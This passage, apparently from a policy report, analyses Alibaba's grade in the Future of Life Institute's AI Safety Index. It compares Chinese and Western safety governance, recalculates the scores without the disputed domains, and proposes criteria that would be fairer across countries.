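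Chinese standards and guidance raise similar concerns. The Shanghai draft standard lists malicious software, help with biological or chemical weapons, deception and self-replication as dangerous abilities, although its section on testing covers only cyberattacks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 calls on developers to test regularly for loss of control, so an American nonprofit that asks Alibaba for such tests is asking for what Chinese official guidance already recommends.

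Whistleblower protection is another example. In March 2025, a group of scholars led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences added it to their proposal for a national AI law, although China has no regulatory framework for it and it can look like a Western concern. According to Concordia AI, companies would have to set up internal reporting channels and could face penalties for retaliation. The law would also protect employees who reveal that someone deliberately distorted a security assessment. The proposal has no official status, but it shows that Chinese legal experts see the same problem as the Index's reviewers.

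The rankings also show little sign of a general penalty for Chinese companies. Two Western companies, xAI and Mistral, scored below Alibaba. The three Chinese companies averaged 0.74, compared with 0.77 for the three Western companies outside the leading group (Meta, xAI and Mistral).

This evidence is weaker than it looks. xAI's product made sexualised images of children, so a scorecard could be unfair to Chinese companies and still rank xAI below Alibaba. The averages also don't show what Alibaba would have scored if it had done the same work in California. But the averages do rule out the simplest complaint, that the Index puts Western companies at the top and Chinese ones at the bottom.

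### What Z.ai's score shows

Z.ai is a more direct test because it is a Chinese company that answered the institute's survey and signed the Seoul commitments. It still scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba, at 0.88 compared with 0.87.

Alibaba and Z.ai both got a D in Information Sharing, where these actions should have helped Z.ai most. Any lead Z.ai had there must have been smaller than 0.3 points, which would have added less than 0.05 to its overall score. So Alibaba's absence from the Western schemes probably doesn't explain why it ranks near the bottom.

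Signing commitments seems to have earned little credit for any company that had little else to show. Mistral, a European company, signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code, but it came last overall and got a D- in Information Sharing. Its result counts against the possibility that reviewers gave Z.ai too little credit because it is Chinese, in which case Alibaba would be right not to sign.

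Z.ai's openness may have worked against it in places. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing, while Alibaba said nothing, and both got an F in Risk Assessment. A company that reads the Index closely could conclude that it gains little by answering questions until it has good answers. This problem comes from how the Index treats missing evidence and would affect a company from any country.

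### When censorship counts as safety

Some critics think the Index was too generous to Chinese rules. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the state. A model that refuses to discuss a political scandal can be following what China considers safety rules, but most of the Index's reviewers and most of Qwen's users abroad wouldn't call that safety.

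Alibaba's account shows how closely safety and censorship are connected. The methods Concordia AI describes, such as pre-approved answers and filters on what users type, would work equally well against a request for a nerve agent and a question about a banned subject. If a company reports only that its filters catch most "non-compliant" content, outsiders can't tell which kind of request it has become better at blocking.

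This makes the December credit for incident reporting look doubtful. The duties mainly concern unlawful content, which in China includes some political speech, so a reviewer who credited Alibaba for them may have unintentionally rewarded censorship.

The objection doesn't apply to everything in the Chinese system. Visible labels on AI-generated videos and limits on the personal data a chatbot collects are useful whatever the government's politics. Concordia AI found that Alibaba's techniques are much like those of Western companies, so Alibaba could use its attack platform to test whether its models help with biological weapons. The Index should credit protections like these individually, not compliance with Chinese law in general.

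### The score without the disputed parts

Readers who think a domain is unfair to Alibaba can remove it and recalculate the overall score. The obvious candidates are Existential Safety, because Chinese companies can argue that the state is responsible for planning against extreme risks, and Information Sharing, because it includes the foreign schemes.

Alibaba's score of 0.87 is an average of six domains, so its domain scores add up to about 5.22. The institute published only letters for the domains, but these limit what each score can be if it rounds down, as its published figures suggest:

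- **Without Existential Safety.** An F means a score from 0 to just under 0.7. Subtracting 0 leaves 5.22, and dividing by five gives 1.04. Subtracting 0.7 leaves 4.52, which gives 0.90.
- **Without Information Sharing.** A D means a score from 1.0 to just under 1.3. Subtracting 1.0 leaves 4.22, which gives 0.84. Subtracting 1.3 leaves 3.92, which gives 0.78.

Removing Information Sharing lowers Alibaba's score because it is the company's second-best domain, even though it seems to be the one most biased against Alibaba.

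The same method works for the other companies in the Future of Life Institute's July edition.

| Company | Published score | Without Existential Safety | Without Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.85–2.93 | 2.45–2.53 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.40–2.48 | 2.14–2.20 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.15–2.21 | 1.81–1.87 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.44–1.58 | 1.24–1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.92–1.06 | 0.80–0.86 |
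| **Alibaba** | **0.87** | **0.90–1.04** | **0.78–0.84** |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.64–0.78 | 0.52–0.58 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.42–0.56 | 0.36–0.42 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.26–0.40 | 0.20–0.26 |

Neither change would move Alibaba past Meta or below xAI. Only its order with Z.ai could change. Without Existential Safety, Alibaba would be 1.11 to 1.31 points behind Google DeepMind, compared with 1.14 in the published scores. Without Information Sharing, the gap would shrink slightly, to between 0.97 and 1.09. Removing both domains would leave Alibaba between 0.80 and 1.06.

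Removing only the G7, EU and Seoul indicators is a more precise test than removing the whole Information Sharing domain, most of which has nothing to do with foreign schemes. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally and gave Alibaba nothing for these three, its domain score came entirely from the other seven. Dividing by seven instead of ten would raise that score by 0.43 to 0.56, and the overall score by 0.07 to 0.09.

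If Alibaba's Safety Frameworks score also rose to the bottom of the D+ range, to correct for the missing report, the two changes together would bring Alibaba to between 0.99 and 1.06, most likely a D. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the report would have impressed reviewers and that they had given Alibaba no credit on the three indicators. Even so, Google DeepMind would still be almost a full point ahead.

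If Alibaba has sent regulators the results of thorough tests for dangerous capabilities, its F in Risk Assessment is badly wrong as a description of the company, and no reweighting would reveal the error.

### What a new governance framework could change

China's guidance on AI risk is developing quickly. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, too late to affect Alibaba's current grade.

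The framework's effect on Alibaba's next grade depends on what regulators do with it. The Future of Life Institute places it in the lowest of five layers, policy guidance, which has no legal force of its own. Version 2.0 called for regular safety tests, but Alibaba had published no tests for dangerous capabilities by the following June. Another version may not lead the company to publish them.

A technical standard based on the framework would matter more, because regulators could use it to assess companies. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft plan covering 24 current and future standards. Concordia AI reports that the committee intended to write new ones on loss of control, risk assessment and the safety of AI agents. A separate committee under the industry ministry planned its own standards within two to three years, which would mean 2027 or 2028. If one of these standards sets out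 how to test whether models help with biological weapons, Alibaba would have a strong reason to run such tests. Reviewers could then use a Chinese standard to judge the company's silence about them.

### Criteria that could work in both countries

A fairer index would score companies on whether they have done each piece of safety work and accept different kinds of proof. For dangerous-capability evaluations, the proof could be a published report, an outside tester's findings or a public summary of a filing with a regulator. An unpublished filing shouldn't count on its own, because customers can't use it and reviewers can't check it. Accepting these kinds of proof would give Chinese companies a realistic way to earn credit without lowering the standard.

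Graders could replace the indicators for named schemes with a single test of whether a company has made specific public promises and whether outsiders can tell if it kept them. They would then judge the Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledges on their content. Alibaba now earns nothing for signing the scheme that its own industry set up. Under this test it would probably earn partial credit, but not full credit, because the Chinese pledges are vague about thresholds.

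Reviewers should also see results for severe harms and political content separately. A Qwen model could then get credit for refusing to help with a cyberattack but not for avoiding a sensitive date in Chinese history.

The institute could miss less evidence by having a Chinese speaker run an extra search, as Stanford's researchers did for their transparency index. It could also send each company its draft entry in the company's own language and ask for corrections. Correcting a draft is much less work than answering the full survey, and a company that ignored the request would have less reason to complain about what reviewers missed.

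Without waiting for any of these changes, Alibaba could publish an English summary of the security assessments it has filed in China, along with the account of its safety teams that CAICT requested. It wouldn't have to join a foreign scheme to do this, and reviewers could use both documents under the current criteria.
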